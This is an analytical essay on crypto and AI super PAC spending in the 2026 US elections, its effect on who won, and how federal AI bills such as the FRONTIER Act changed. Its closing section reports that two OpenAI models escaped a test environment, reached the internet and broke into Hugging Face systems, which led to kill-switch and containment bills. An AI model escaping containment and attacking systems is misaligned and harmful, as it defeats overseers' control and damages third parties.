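They did win it. The CLARITY Act will expire on 3 January 2027 unless the old Congress passes it (Daodu 2026, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*). Passage by then is possible but unlikely, according to an industry study summarised in *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process* (Bulusu 2026). In early December Patrick Witt, a former White House crypto adviser, put the chance of reviving even parts of the bill below 50% (Basis Desk 2026, *Patrick Witt*).

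### Crypto's 2026 results

The crypto industry opposed Brown despite his softer line. By April, conservative crypto groups had already committed $8 million against him. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that by November the industry had spent more than $64 million opposing him and supporting the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, the most it has ever spent on one race. *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Brown won, leading 48.5% to 46.6% when CNN called the race with 88% of the vote counted.

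Between the two elections the industry's spending in Ohio rose by more than half, and the margin moved about 5 points in Brown's favour. Brown might have won by more without the ads, so the result doesn't show that they did nothing or backfired. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson that the biggest factor was Trump's falling popularity. By the same reasoning, anyone who attributes the industry's 2026 defeat to Trump should also attribute its 2024 victory partly to him.

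Fairshake preferred to talk about its overall record. A spokesman told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake won 74 of 74 where its candidate was the favourite and 10 of 18 where the race was competitive, and about half of its $154.5 million backed losers. (Her figures add up to 84 of 92, so the two counts must differ slightly in what they include.)

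The 74 wins can't show whether money elects people, because those candidates would almost certainly have won anyway. The 10 wins in 18 competitive races are only slightly more informative. If Fairshake's candidates had a 50% chance in each race and its money had no effect, they would win 10 or more about 41% of the time. If its money raised their chance to 60%, the expected number of wins would be 10.8. Eighteen races are too few to distinguish a network that has no effect from one that is fairly effective.

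The difference between primaries and general elections in those races is a little more informative. In competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million of the industry's $48.5 million backed winners, while Fairshake won only one of four competitive general elections. This fits the idea that ads matter more where party labels don't guide voters, but the industry also spent heavily in primaries it lost. Fairshake spent over $10 million against Juliana Stratton in Illinois, and she won both the primary and the seat. Fortune (2026) reported that crypto and AI ads there mostly promised to fight Trump and only occasionally alluded to their industries.

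Fairshake's choice of races helps show what it wanted. Its one competitive win in November was in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million to stop Dan Osborn, an independent who had spoken well of crypto. A donor that cared only about electing people who share its views would have had little reason to oppose him, but the incumbent, Pete Ricketts, sat on the Banking Committee. Chamon and Kaplan, following Grossman and Helpman, distinguish an electoral motive for giving, which aims to change who wins, from an influence motive, which aims to change what candidates will do. Fairshake seems to have had both motives in Nebraska, since the race was close and a win would keep an ally on the Banking Committee.

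White argues that Fairshake's power in Congress rested on lawmakers' fear, and that they now have much less reason for it. *Brown’s Ohio Win Is a Setback for Crypto, Digital Chamber Says* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Digital Chamber, a crypto trade group, called Brown's return a major setback that may shape his party's policy, so the group evidently sees a loss of power too. The next Congress will test White's claim. If fear made Pappas and others friendlier to crypto, some of them should become less friendly now that Brown, Fairshake's most famous target, has won. If they changed their minds on the merits, or because they noticed how many of their voters own crypto, his victory should make no difference to them.

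### How AI differs

The threat to the crypto industry came largely from a federal agency, so a president could give the industry much of what it wanted by appointing friendlier regulators. Such appointments explain most of crypto's success in 2025, but they would help AI companies less, because developers of frontier AI face duties written into state law, which no president can remove alone. AI companies need the kind of statute that the crypto industry failed to get in September 2026.

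Fairshake also had no rival of similar size, whereas Leading the Future faces Public First. Leading the Future's side had spent less than a fifth as much as Fairshake on federal elections by early November. If Fairshake could not keep Democratic votes for its main bill with more money and no organised opponent, the AI industry's super PACs should find it even harder to do so.

Public opinion supports the same conclusion. Most Americans want safety rules for AI, while few people have a view on which agency should regulate a digital token. A legislator who gives way on crypto takes a small risk with voters, but one who gives way on AI safety duties could lose substantial support, at least where the duty is simple enough to explain in a campaign ad.

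The two industries also differ in how easily a politician can comply with their demands. Crypto donors relied on a published grade, and Pappas could see what it took to turn an F into an A. AI donors' demand for "a national regulatory framework" is much vaguer. If a member supported yearly audits, a licensed assessor and full preemption together, it is unclear whether Leading the Future would support or oppose that member. Threats and promises both work badly when politicians don't know the terms, so AI donors have a reason to either publish clearer ones or share them privately.

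## Whether money changed who was elected in 2026

Donors can change AI safety rules by influencing who is elected only if their ads decide a race and the winner acts differently on AI than the loser would have. The most expensive 2026 race involving AI-industry money did not clearly meet either condition.

### The New York primary

Representative Jerry Nadler was giving up his seat in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary on 23 June would in effect choose his successor. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for frontier AI developers, and Leading the Future made him its main target.

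According to Sataua, the network spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Rogelberg's total is higher, at $27 million, because it includes other safety groups, which bring the spending for Bores to $19 million. Those groups probably include Dream NYC, which Gage lists as an ally of Public First and which gets its money from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

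Outside spending on the race exceeded $40 million, the most for any House primary of the cycle, and AI groups supplied about two-thirds of it. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Micah Lasher, another assembly member. This was more than Leading the Future spent attacking Bores, and it had no obvious connection with AI. Lasher won with 39% of the vote. Bores finished a close second in a field of five, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third.

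It is hard to say whether the attacks made Bores lose. He lost by only a few thousand votes, so $8 million of hostile ads could have changed the result. But Rogelberg reports that Lasher was expected to win anyway, and AI groups spent over twice as much for Bores as against him. If a dollar of ads had the same effect on either side, Bores would have lost by more without any AI money. Removing only Leading the Future's spending might have elected him, though Public First might then have spent much less.

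Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026), published the day before the vote, argued that the crypto industry's methods don't work for AI and that Bores had gained support after the attacks began. His defeat doesn't refute this, since he could have gained support and still lost, but "spectacular failure" was a bold description to publish before the result was known.

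### A person or a position

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and Axios reported that he also supports a moratorium on building data centres. After winning, he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. In his victory speech he told the two AI camps, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." If Leading the Future wanted a vote against strict rules from this district, its $8.1 million did not secure one, and at most kept out Bores, who knew the law best.

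Public First didn't get what it wanted either, because the winner supported regulation but didn't owe the victory to its supporters. Adam Kovacevich of the trade group Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that they had hoped to say they elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

Lasher had put his name to the same law as Bores, but Leading the Future did not target him, so the risk seems to come from being the best-known author of a safety bill rather than from supporting one. That could still affect the rules, because every bill needs someone to lead it and the risk may discourage lawmakers from doing so. But lawmakers could also see that Bores attracted $19 million in help and went from obscurity to a near win.

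The campaign against Bores is less of a threat to other lawmakers who write AI safety bills if Leading the Future won't run another like it. The network's spokespeople said little about his defeat, and a person familiar with its strategy said in an article on Encode AI's website that it was unlikely to run another such negative campaign. The source was anonymous and Encode AI supports safety rules, but Leading the Future did not mount another attack on that scale before November. It could still oppose a bill's author less visibly by paying for positive ads about the other candidate.

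Bot Mutiny reports that Bores thinks the money raised AI's profile as a political issue, though as a defeated candidate he has a motive to think so. Axios was more cautious in July, writing that candidates were not yet clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

### Other primaries

Leading the Future had better results in Texas, where retirements and new district lines had left many Republican seats open. The Texas Tribune followed seven congressional candidates who had together received more than $2.8 million from AI super PACs by March. The network's Republican arm, American Mission, helped three of them win nominations: Chris Gober (about $747,000), Jessica Steinmann ($511,000) and Jace Yarbrough (almost $130,000).

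Gober's race is the one where money most plausibly changed the outcome. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising on his behalf, in a crowded race with no incumbent, where voters had little other information. The case is weaker in the other races. Yarbrough became the nominee when the runner-up dropped out of the runoff. In the Lubbock district, American Mission spent $579,000 on Tom Sell, but only after he had won 40% of the vote in the first round, more than twice the share of any rival.

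Even if the ads won Gober the nomination, they affect AI rules only if his rivals would have voted differently. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, told the Tribune that the strategy "is to elect kindred spirits". In a Republican primary in Texas, several of the losing candidates may also have shared the funders' views.

The same doubt applies to Public First's work there. Its Democratic arm spent nearly $150,000 to help Colin Allred unseat Representative Julie Johnson in a runoff. Allred wanted a federal framework that left state rules in place, but Johnson had also called on Congress to regulate AI. Their sharpest public disagreement about AI was over Allred's campaign chatbot, which spoke as his puppy and which Johnson said spread misinformation. Public First also backed two Republicans, Carlos De La Cruz ($480,000 before the March primary) and Alex Mealer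 ($234,000), who both won nominations.

In North Carolina, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican nomination in the 1st District, according to White. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who kept her nomination, and De La Cruz were the only candidates in the country who each had more than $1 million in support from groups sceptical of AI. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) includes both but mistakenly places Foushee in California.

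The Illinois primaries show that heavy outside spending does not always decide who wins. According to White, AI groups advertised there, but the largest technology spending came from crypto, and La Shawn Ford won his House race and Juliana Stratton won her Senate race despite it.

By the summer, Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and all of them except Bores had won, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Leading the Future spent more than $24 million on primaries through June, according to the same article. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries in total, which leaves around $27 million for Public First. Roughly half of Public First's money went to Bores.

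### The November results

The table lists the November races with the clearest records of AI money. Some of the money dates from the primaries. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that favours AI development and backed Republicans. Guardrails Alliance opposes the industry.

| Race | AI money | Result | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $3.2–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% | Sataua; Gage |
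| Montana 1 | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost, 45.7% to 51.5% | Sataua |
| North Carolina 1 | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R); Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost, 46.8% to 50.1% | White; Sataua |
| Florida 25 | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% | Sataua |
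| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% | Sataua |
| Colorado 8 | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) | Rutinel won | White |
| Alabama 2 | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Marques lost | White |
| Texas 35 | Public First: at least $480,000 for Carlos De La Cruz (R) | De La Cruz lost | The Texas Tribune; Gage |
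| Texas 9 | Public First: $234,000 for Alex Mealer (R) | Mealer lost | The Texas Tribune; Gage |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: about $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost | White |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost | White |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost | White |
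| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost | White |

Public First also backed three other Democrats who won: Brian Poindexter in Ohio's 7th District, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania's 7th and Scott Wiener in California's 11th. Wiener wrote SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, so the network helped send one advocate of AI regulation to Congress. But his San Francisco district was sure to elect a Democrat, and any effect the money had would have come earlier in the contest.

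Estimates of AI-industry spending in South Carolina differ. Gage gives $3.2 million from election filings, White nearly $4.1 million, Rouhandeh $4.5 million and Sataua $4.8 million. White's and Sataua's figures come from the same tracker on the same morning. The counts may differ in how they treat Building the Future, the pro-data-centre super PAC that joined the race late, and in how many last-minute filings they include. Complete reports were due on 3 December. By any of these counts, the industry spent more here than on any other competitive general election, and the side it backed lost by more than four points.

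Late counting did not improve the industry's results. On the morning after the election, White listed four races as too close to call: Michigan 4, California 34, Montana 1 and Arizona 1. Flint conceded in Montana before the Associated Press called the race. By 6 November, Gage had recorded defeats for Flint, Jay Feely in Arizona and Jimmy Gomez in California. Guardrails Alliance had opposed all three. The industry-backed candidate also lost in Michigan 4, where most of the money came from crypto.

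Gage writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive general election it entered, but also credits it with Moskowitz's win in Florida's 25th district. These statements are consistent if the Florida race doesn't count as competitive. White calls a race competitive if the Cook Political Report, an independent forecaster, rated it a toss-up or leaning to one side, and the Florida race is not among the 16 on White's post-election list. Sataua includes it among the closest races. Leading the Future therefore won either none of three competitive races or one of four, depending on whether Florida is counted. Public First lost in Florida despite outspending Leading the Future there by more than three to one.

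### Why win rates mislead

A network can have a high win rate without affecting a single election. Suppose its ads have no effect, and it backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 10 who each have a 40% chance. On average, about 43 of the 50 would win, or 86%. If the network also backed 50 more candidates who each had a 98% chance, its expected win rate would rise to 92%.

Citation Needed's *Elections* lists 20 candidates whose own campaigns received money from AI companies or executives, in races that no AI super PAC entered. Eleven of them reached the general election as likely or solid favourites, and all 11 won. Two others, Zach Nunn of Iowa and Mike Lawler of New York, were in races rated leaning or toss-up, and both lost.

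White's *Election results* covers 88 seats where crypto and AI super PACs spent money in the primaries. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91%), but only 72% of the money was spent on the winning side. The percentages differ because the groups spent small sums on many easy races and large sums on a few hard ones.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan. Ads for a candidate who is bound to win don't change who holds office, so the donors presumably had another aim. White thinks such spending is meant to buy or reward loyalty and to raise the group's win rate. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told the Texas Tribune that candidates usually notice who spends on their behalf. He expects policymakers of all kinds to at least hear the industry out, because it will presumably spend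 again.

The choice of recipients supports the view that donors were seeking access. AI companies and executives gave over $100,000 each to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats. Neither needed help to keep his seat, but whichever party won, one of them was likely to decide which AI bills reached the House floor. Industry donors also gave to both candidates for the Senate in North Carolina. Counting wins and losses would not show whether donors got the access they sought.

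Money spent in a safe seat can still affect who is elected if it goes into the primary. Representative Ritchie Torres, who holds a solidly Democratic seat in New York, was the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million from groups that favour AI development, according to Rouhandeh. White's tracker shows that nearly all of the $2.8 million that crypto and AI groups spent supporting him went into his primary, the only stage at which he could realistically have lost.

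### Separating the money from the Democratic wave

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The morning after the vote, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reported that they had flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats, including their first Senate win in Kansas since 1932, and more than two dozen House seats. Gage later counted more than 40 House seats. *DNC chair says 'big tent' take in midterm sweep could fuel 2028* (Hallas, 2026) reported that the party was also on track to control both the legislature and the governor's office in at least five battleground states.

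Any Republican in a close race was therefore in trouble, whoever was paying for the ads. Sorting the two networks' best-documented candidates by party makes this plain:

| Wins among backed candidates | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Guessing that the Democrats would win and the Republicans would lose would have been right for 12 of the 13 candidates. The exception was Ricketts, a Republican who won against an independent rather than a Democrat. Guessing that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose would have been right for 8.

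The groups that campaigned against the industry's allies had the best record. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, and so did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. Gage calls this "11 for 11", but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so the groups had ten targets. Nine were Republicans, and Gage seems right to warn that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the national swing to the Democrats. That swing could explain every defeat except that of Gomez, the Los Angeles Democrat.

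Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the members of Congress most in favour of AI were the most likely to lose. Newsweek had scored every member from AI sceptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats it had counted so far were boosters. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many Republican boosters in similar seats survived. If 80% of the Republicans at risk of losing were boosters, and AI had no effect on the results, there would still be about a 40% chance that 13 or more of the 15 losers were boosters.

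A better test would compare the results of candidates with AI money to those of similar candidates without it. A researcher could predict each result from the district's past votes and the national swing, then check whether the backed candidates did better than predicted. There are too few races for this to work well. Suppose results typically differ from such predictions by 5 points. The average difference for 12 backed candidates would then have a standard error of about 1.4 points (5 ÷ √12), so an effect of 1 or 2 points from the ads would be hard to distinguish from chance. Detecting a 1-point effect would take about 100 races, and AI groups entered only 68, spending very little in many of them.

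The raw results show no apparent relationship between AI money and who won. Republican senators or candidates lost in South Carolina with millions of dollars of AI money supporting them, in Maine with $810,000 and in Kansas with $81,000.

The networks did not decide who controls Congress either. More than 40 House seats changed hands, so a dozen races could not have altered the majority. Roberts expects the effect on AI policy to depend mainly on which party holds the majority and which committees the new members join, which limits how much the networks could have changed policy by influencing who was elected.

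Even when a seat changed party, the change may be a poor guide to how its new holder will vote on AI safety rules such as audits. Newsweek's scores put the average Republican and the average Democrat close together on AI safety and on regulation. The parties were far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 out of 5 (leaning towards the boosters) and Democrats averaged 1.97.

### What experiments suggest about ads

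Field experiments suggest that campaigning has small effects on whom people vote for in November general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Kalla and Broockman, combined 40 existing experiments with nine new ones. In such experiments, a campaign contacts a randomly chosen group of voters but not a similar group, and researchers compare how the two groups vote or say they will vote. The best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

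The researchers found that campaign contact persuaded voters in only two situations. In the first, a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had invested heavily in finding the voters who might care. In the second, campaigns contacted people long before the election and researchers measured the effect immediately, but it faded before election day.

Most of the experiments tested visits, phone calls and mail. Very few tested television or online ads, on which super PACs spend most heavily, so the estimate of zero is less certain for those ads. The result also concerns adding contact to a campaign already under way, so it doesn't mean that a candidate could stop campaigning and lose nothing.

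Many Democrats ran ads similar to Annie Andrews's "Data Center Darline" ads in South Carolina, a race that might look like a case of the unpopular position. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races in which Democrats or their allies ran ads about holding technology companies to account, at a cost of up to $60 million. One ad attacked Buckhout for taking help from an AI super PAC. Newsweek puts Democratic spending on ads against data centres at $140 million, which must be based on a broader definition.

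Either sum is several times what Leading the Future spent on the general election, so its opponents could afford to turn its support into a liability. But if Kalla and Broockman's findings explain why the industry's ads failed, they are equally a reason to doubt the ads on the other side. Their exception covers campaigns that carefully search for persuadable voters, not ones that broadcast a nickname to a whole state. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, argues that so many campaigns would not have paid for the message without testing it first. That is decent evidence that the message polled well, but much weaker evidence that it changed votes. According to Gage, 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but voters who had already chosen a party for other reasons could have given the same answer.

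Ads are more likely to persuade voters in primaries than in general elections, because party labels don't guide the choice and a few ads may be most of what voters hear about a little-known candidate. Kalla and Broockman found persuasive effects in primaries and in ballot-measure campaigns. For donors who want to change who holds office, Gober's open seat in Texas was a much better place to spend than South Carolina in November, and both networks put most of their money into primaries. But a party's primary candidates often agree about AI too, as Bores and Lasher did.

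### How the networks explain the results

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan, and its co-founder Brad Carson said, "We showed our might." The industry did lose the races it spent the most on. But four of the five Republicans Public First backed also lost. The network's plan depends on having champions in both parties, and it will have fewer Republican allies than it sought if the next Congress takes up a safety bill that needs Republican votes.

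Leading the Future says it is "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 will show who really cares. After the New York primary, its co-founder Josh Vlasto had said only that it would keep backing candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". It finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. Legislators who write AI bills in 2027 will know that the network still has money to spend, and that its most expensive attack ended with the election of another sponsor of the law its target had sponsored.

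## Whether money moved federal rules

The Senate appears to have held only one roll-call vote on whether states may enforce their own AI laws, and that vote came before either Leading the Future or Public First existed. Since then, federal policy has moved through executive orders, draft bills and voluntary agreements, which put few legislators on the record. The evidence about money's influence therefore comes mostly from dates and the wording of those documents.

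| When | Federal step | Political money active at the time | Result for AI safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | House passes a ban on enforcing state AI laws; Senate removes it | Corporate lobbying, but neither super PAC network | State laws survive |
| November–December 2025 | House leaders try to put preemption in the defence bill | Leading the Future, with over $100 million announced; Public First just starting | State laws survive |
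| 11 December 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | As above, plus the Brockmans' $25 million to Trump's super PAC | Threat of lawsuits and lost funds for states |
| March 2026 | White House proposals for a federal law | Both networks in the primaries; Anthropic's first $20 million | A request to Congress |
| June 2026 | Order on voluntary model reviews; Great American AI Act draft | Height of the New York primary; ads against the draft's preemption clause | No binding duty |
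| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's second $20 million | A bill in committee |
| September 2026 | White House accord with AI executives; senators block two safety bills | No new gifts to Leading the Future's main super PAC | Voluntary promises |
| 19 November 2026 | Updated FRONTIER Act; SAFE AI Act outline | Leading the Future holds over $20 million after its election losses | Proposals for the next Congress |

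### The 2025 moratorium

House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into President Trump's 2025 budget bill, which the House passed in May by 215 votes to 214. The Senate can pass such bills with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, so this was probably the easiest route to preempting state laws that the industry would ever get. Senate rules limit these bills to provisions that mainly concern money, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband grants.

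Two Republicans publicly changed position. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said that she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the ban, and that she would vote no if it came back with the ban still in it. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed with Cruz on 29 June to a five-year version of the ban with exemptions for children's safety and performers' likenesses. She withdrew from the agreement a day later, and on 1 July the Senate adopted her amendment to remove the ban.

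Money explains neither case well. No AI super PAC existed yet to reward or punish either lawmaker. Greene objected after finding out what was in the bill. Blackburn's constituents include Nashville's music industry, and Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect performers' voices from AI copies, so her constituents had an interest in state AI laws before the fight began.

The 99 to 1 margin makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. Cruz voted to remove the ban after losing Blackburn's support. Democrats held 47 seats and needed 51 votes to strike the ban, so they needed only four Republicans. The other 49 Republicans might have voted to keep it if their votes could have changed the outcome.

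### The defence bill and the December order

By November 2025 Leading the Future had announced its funding and named Alex Bores as its first target. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise was looking for a way to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, and Trump was publicly calling for a single federal standard. In early December Scalise conceded that the defence bill was the wrong place for preemption.

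The industry had now failed twice in about five months, first without a super PAC and then with one. That counts against the money having had a large effect on Congress in the super PAC's first months. But leaders dropped the idea before a vote, so the super PAC might have won over some members, though too few to change the outcome.

Trump then bypassed Congress. In an order of 11 December, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money, the same threat Cruz had used in the Senate. The order cancelled no state law, and the task force still has to persuade a judge that a law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal rule. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill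 for Congress, but told them to leave child-safety laws alone. Child safety was one of the issues that had turned Republicans against the moratorium, so its defeat in Congress seems to have shaped the order too.

Trump's record is the simplest explanation for the order. He promised in December 2023 to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI, about seven months before Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz announced their support for him. In July 2025 he called for one federal standard in place of 50 state ones, a month before Leading the Future launched. The Brockmans made their gift to his super PAC in the second half of that year. On these dates, the money came after he had taken his position, as amplification predicts.

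The record has a gap, though, because cancelling a federal order is a different policy from blocking state laws, and Trump took up the second only after he had brought in advisers from the industry. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had hosted a fundraiser for him in 2024. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. If money helped produce the December order, it most likely did so through the 2024 presidential campaign, which gave some donors' colleagues and friends a place in the government. The congressional super PACs that attract most of the attention had little to do with it. Even the campaign money's influence is hard to prove, because a president who already wanted light regulation had reason to hire such people anyway.

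Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict the contrast between the order and the Senate vote. Few voters follow an executive order about litigation and broadband grants, and a president can sign one without asking any legislator to defend it to constituents. But the president already agreed with the industry and at least four Republican senators did not, which could also explain the contrast. The two episodes can't show how much of the difference came from the lack of public attention.

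### The White House's proposals and the June draft

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its legislative proposals. It asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" and not to create a new federal regulator for AI. AI super PACs' spending on congressional primaries that month can't have caused the proposals, because they carried out an instruction from the December order.

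The administration then moved slightly toward oversight. Anthropic announced Mythos and its cyber capabilities in April, and at the start of June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Roll Call reported the order together with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released later that week.

Both camps were pressing Congress hard at the time. OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, and Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) launched its Massachusetts ads against a ban on state AI laws. The sponsors published their 269-page draft on 4 June. These efforts cannot have shaped it much, because people in Washington had been expecting it for some time.

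The draft's preemption clause, section 121 in the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, covered much more than safety laws. According to Roll Call, another document from Trahan's office gave examples of the laws affected, including a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data and part of another California law on watermarking.

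House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted one opposing statement that called the draft "a giveaway to the AI industry". The *Examiner* pointed out that the federal government could freeze a state attorney general's lawsuit by filing its own. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, an industry trade group, supported the effort in general but told Roll Call that he wanted changes to its "aggressive auditing regime".

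### What changed between June and July

The FRONTIER Act appeared seven weeks later. It revised the commerce parts of the June draft, so comparing the two texts shows unusually clearly what changed while both sides were lobbying. The table's June column draws on the summary from Trahan's office and on Roll Call, and its July column draws on Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

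| Subject | June draft | July bill | Rules become |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Any law aimed at developing AI models | Laws on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | More binding |
| How long | Three years | No end date | Less binding |
| Outside judgement on whether safeguards are adequate | All large developers, twice a year | Very large developers only | Less binding |
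| Content of safety frameworks | Topics listed in the law | Listed topics plus minimum requirements that the government sets | More binding |
| Emergency orders | None | Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model | More binding |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | No section on them | Less binding |

The first change can be traced to Public Knowledge, a consumer group that opposed the June draft because it considered the preemption clause too broad. The group endorsed the July bill after the sponsors narrowed the clause. *ICYMI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, credits the group's criticism for the change. As a sponsor, Trahan has an obvious interest in that account, but the group's reversal supports it. California's law on training-data summaries would probably survive under the narrower clause.

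The third change resembles what NetChoice asked for. For a developer with $1 billion in annual revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years, the June draft would have required a licensed assessor to judge its safeguards twice a year. Under the July bill, an auditor would check once a year whether the developer had followed its own framework, but nobody licensed would have to judge whether the framework was good enough. The change benefits mid-sized companies. The largest developers, which have the most lobbyists, would still face full assessment.

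The industry's influence might explain this. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, so lighter rules for challengers would suit it. But Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and a sponsor of the bill, gave an ordinary policy reason in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Representative Lori Trahan's office. He said the bill should cover the handful of companies building the most powerful models and leave smaller innovators free to work. One trade group's public complaint and a change in the same direction are far from enough to show that the complaint caused the change.

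The sponsors may have left out the whistleblower section for procedural reasons, since they had cut a very broad draft down to its commerce provisions, and labour protections usually go to a different committee.

The lost end date could matter more than any of these. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the bill doesn't make preemption depend on the new federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency requirements, perhaps after a lawsuit from an industry group, states still couldn't write their own. For catastrophic risk, companies would then have something close to the 2025 moratorium, with no end date. The post assumes that the sponsors didn't intend this and suggests that one extra sentence would fix it.

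Developers might welcome even the emergency power in one respect. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes orders under this power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company would get a hearing and access to a court, which it might not get if a president acted without a set process.

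These dates also offer a check on deterrence. Bores lost his primary on 23 June, halfway between the two texts, after Leading the Future campaigned against him. All six members who released the June draft still sponsored the July bill, which was stronger than the draft in some places and weaker in others. If the campaign had frightened them, some should have dropped out or the bill should have been plainly weaker. But they were already committed, and this check can't detect members who considered joining them and decided against it.

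### The containment breach and the warnings that followed

The week the FRONTIER Act was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the breach in her statement supporting the bill.

The dates make it unlikely that the breach led to the bill's emergency powers. The printed text carries a stamp from the morning of 22 July. Its section on emergency orders runs to about 16 pages, with timetables for hearings, renewals and appeals, and probably took more than a few days to write. Unless OpenAI had warned the sponsors privately, the powers came from earlier worries or from the seven weeks of consultation.

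The breach had a much clearer effect on what Congress did next. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had a bill ready that would require developers to be able to shut their models down and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) places the bill days after the breach was disclosed. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said he wanted to add explicit rules to it on containing models during tests. Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that he was also pushing for a committee vote in September. Senator Josh Hawley sent Altman 16 questions about the attack before a planned subcommittee investigation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks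 fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*.

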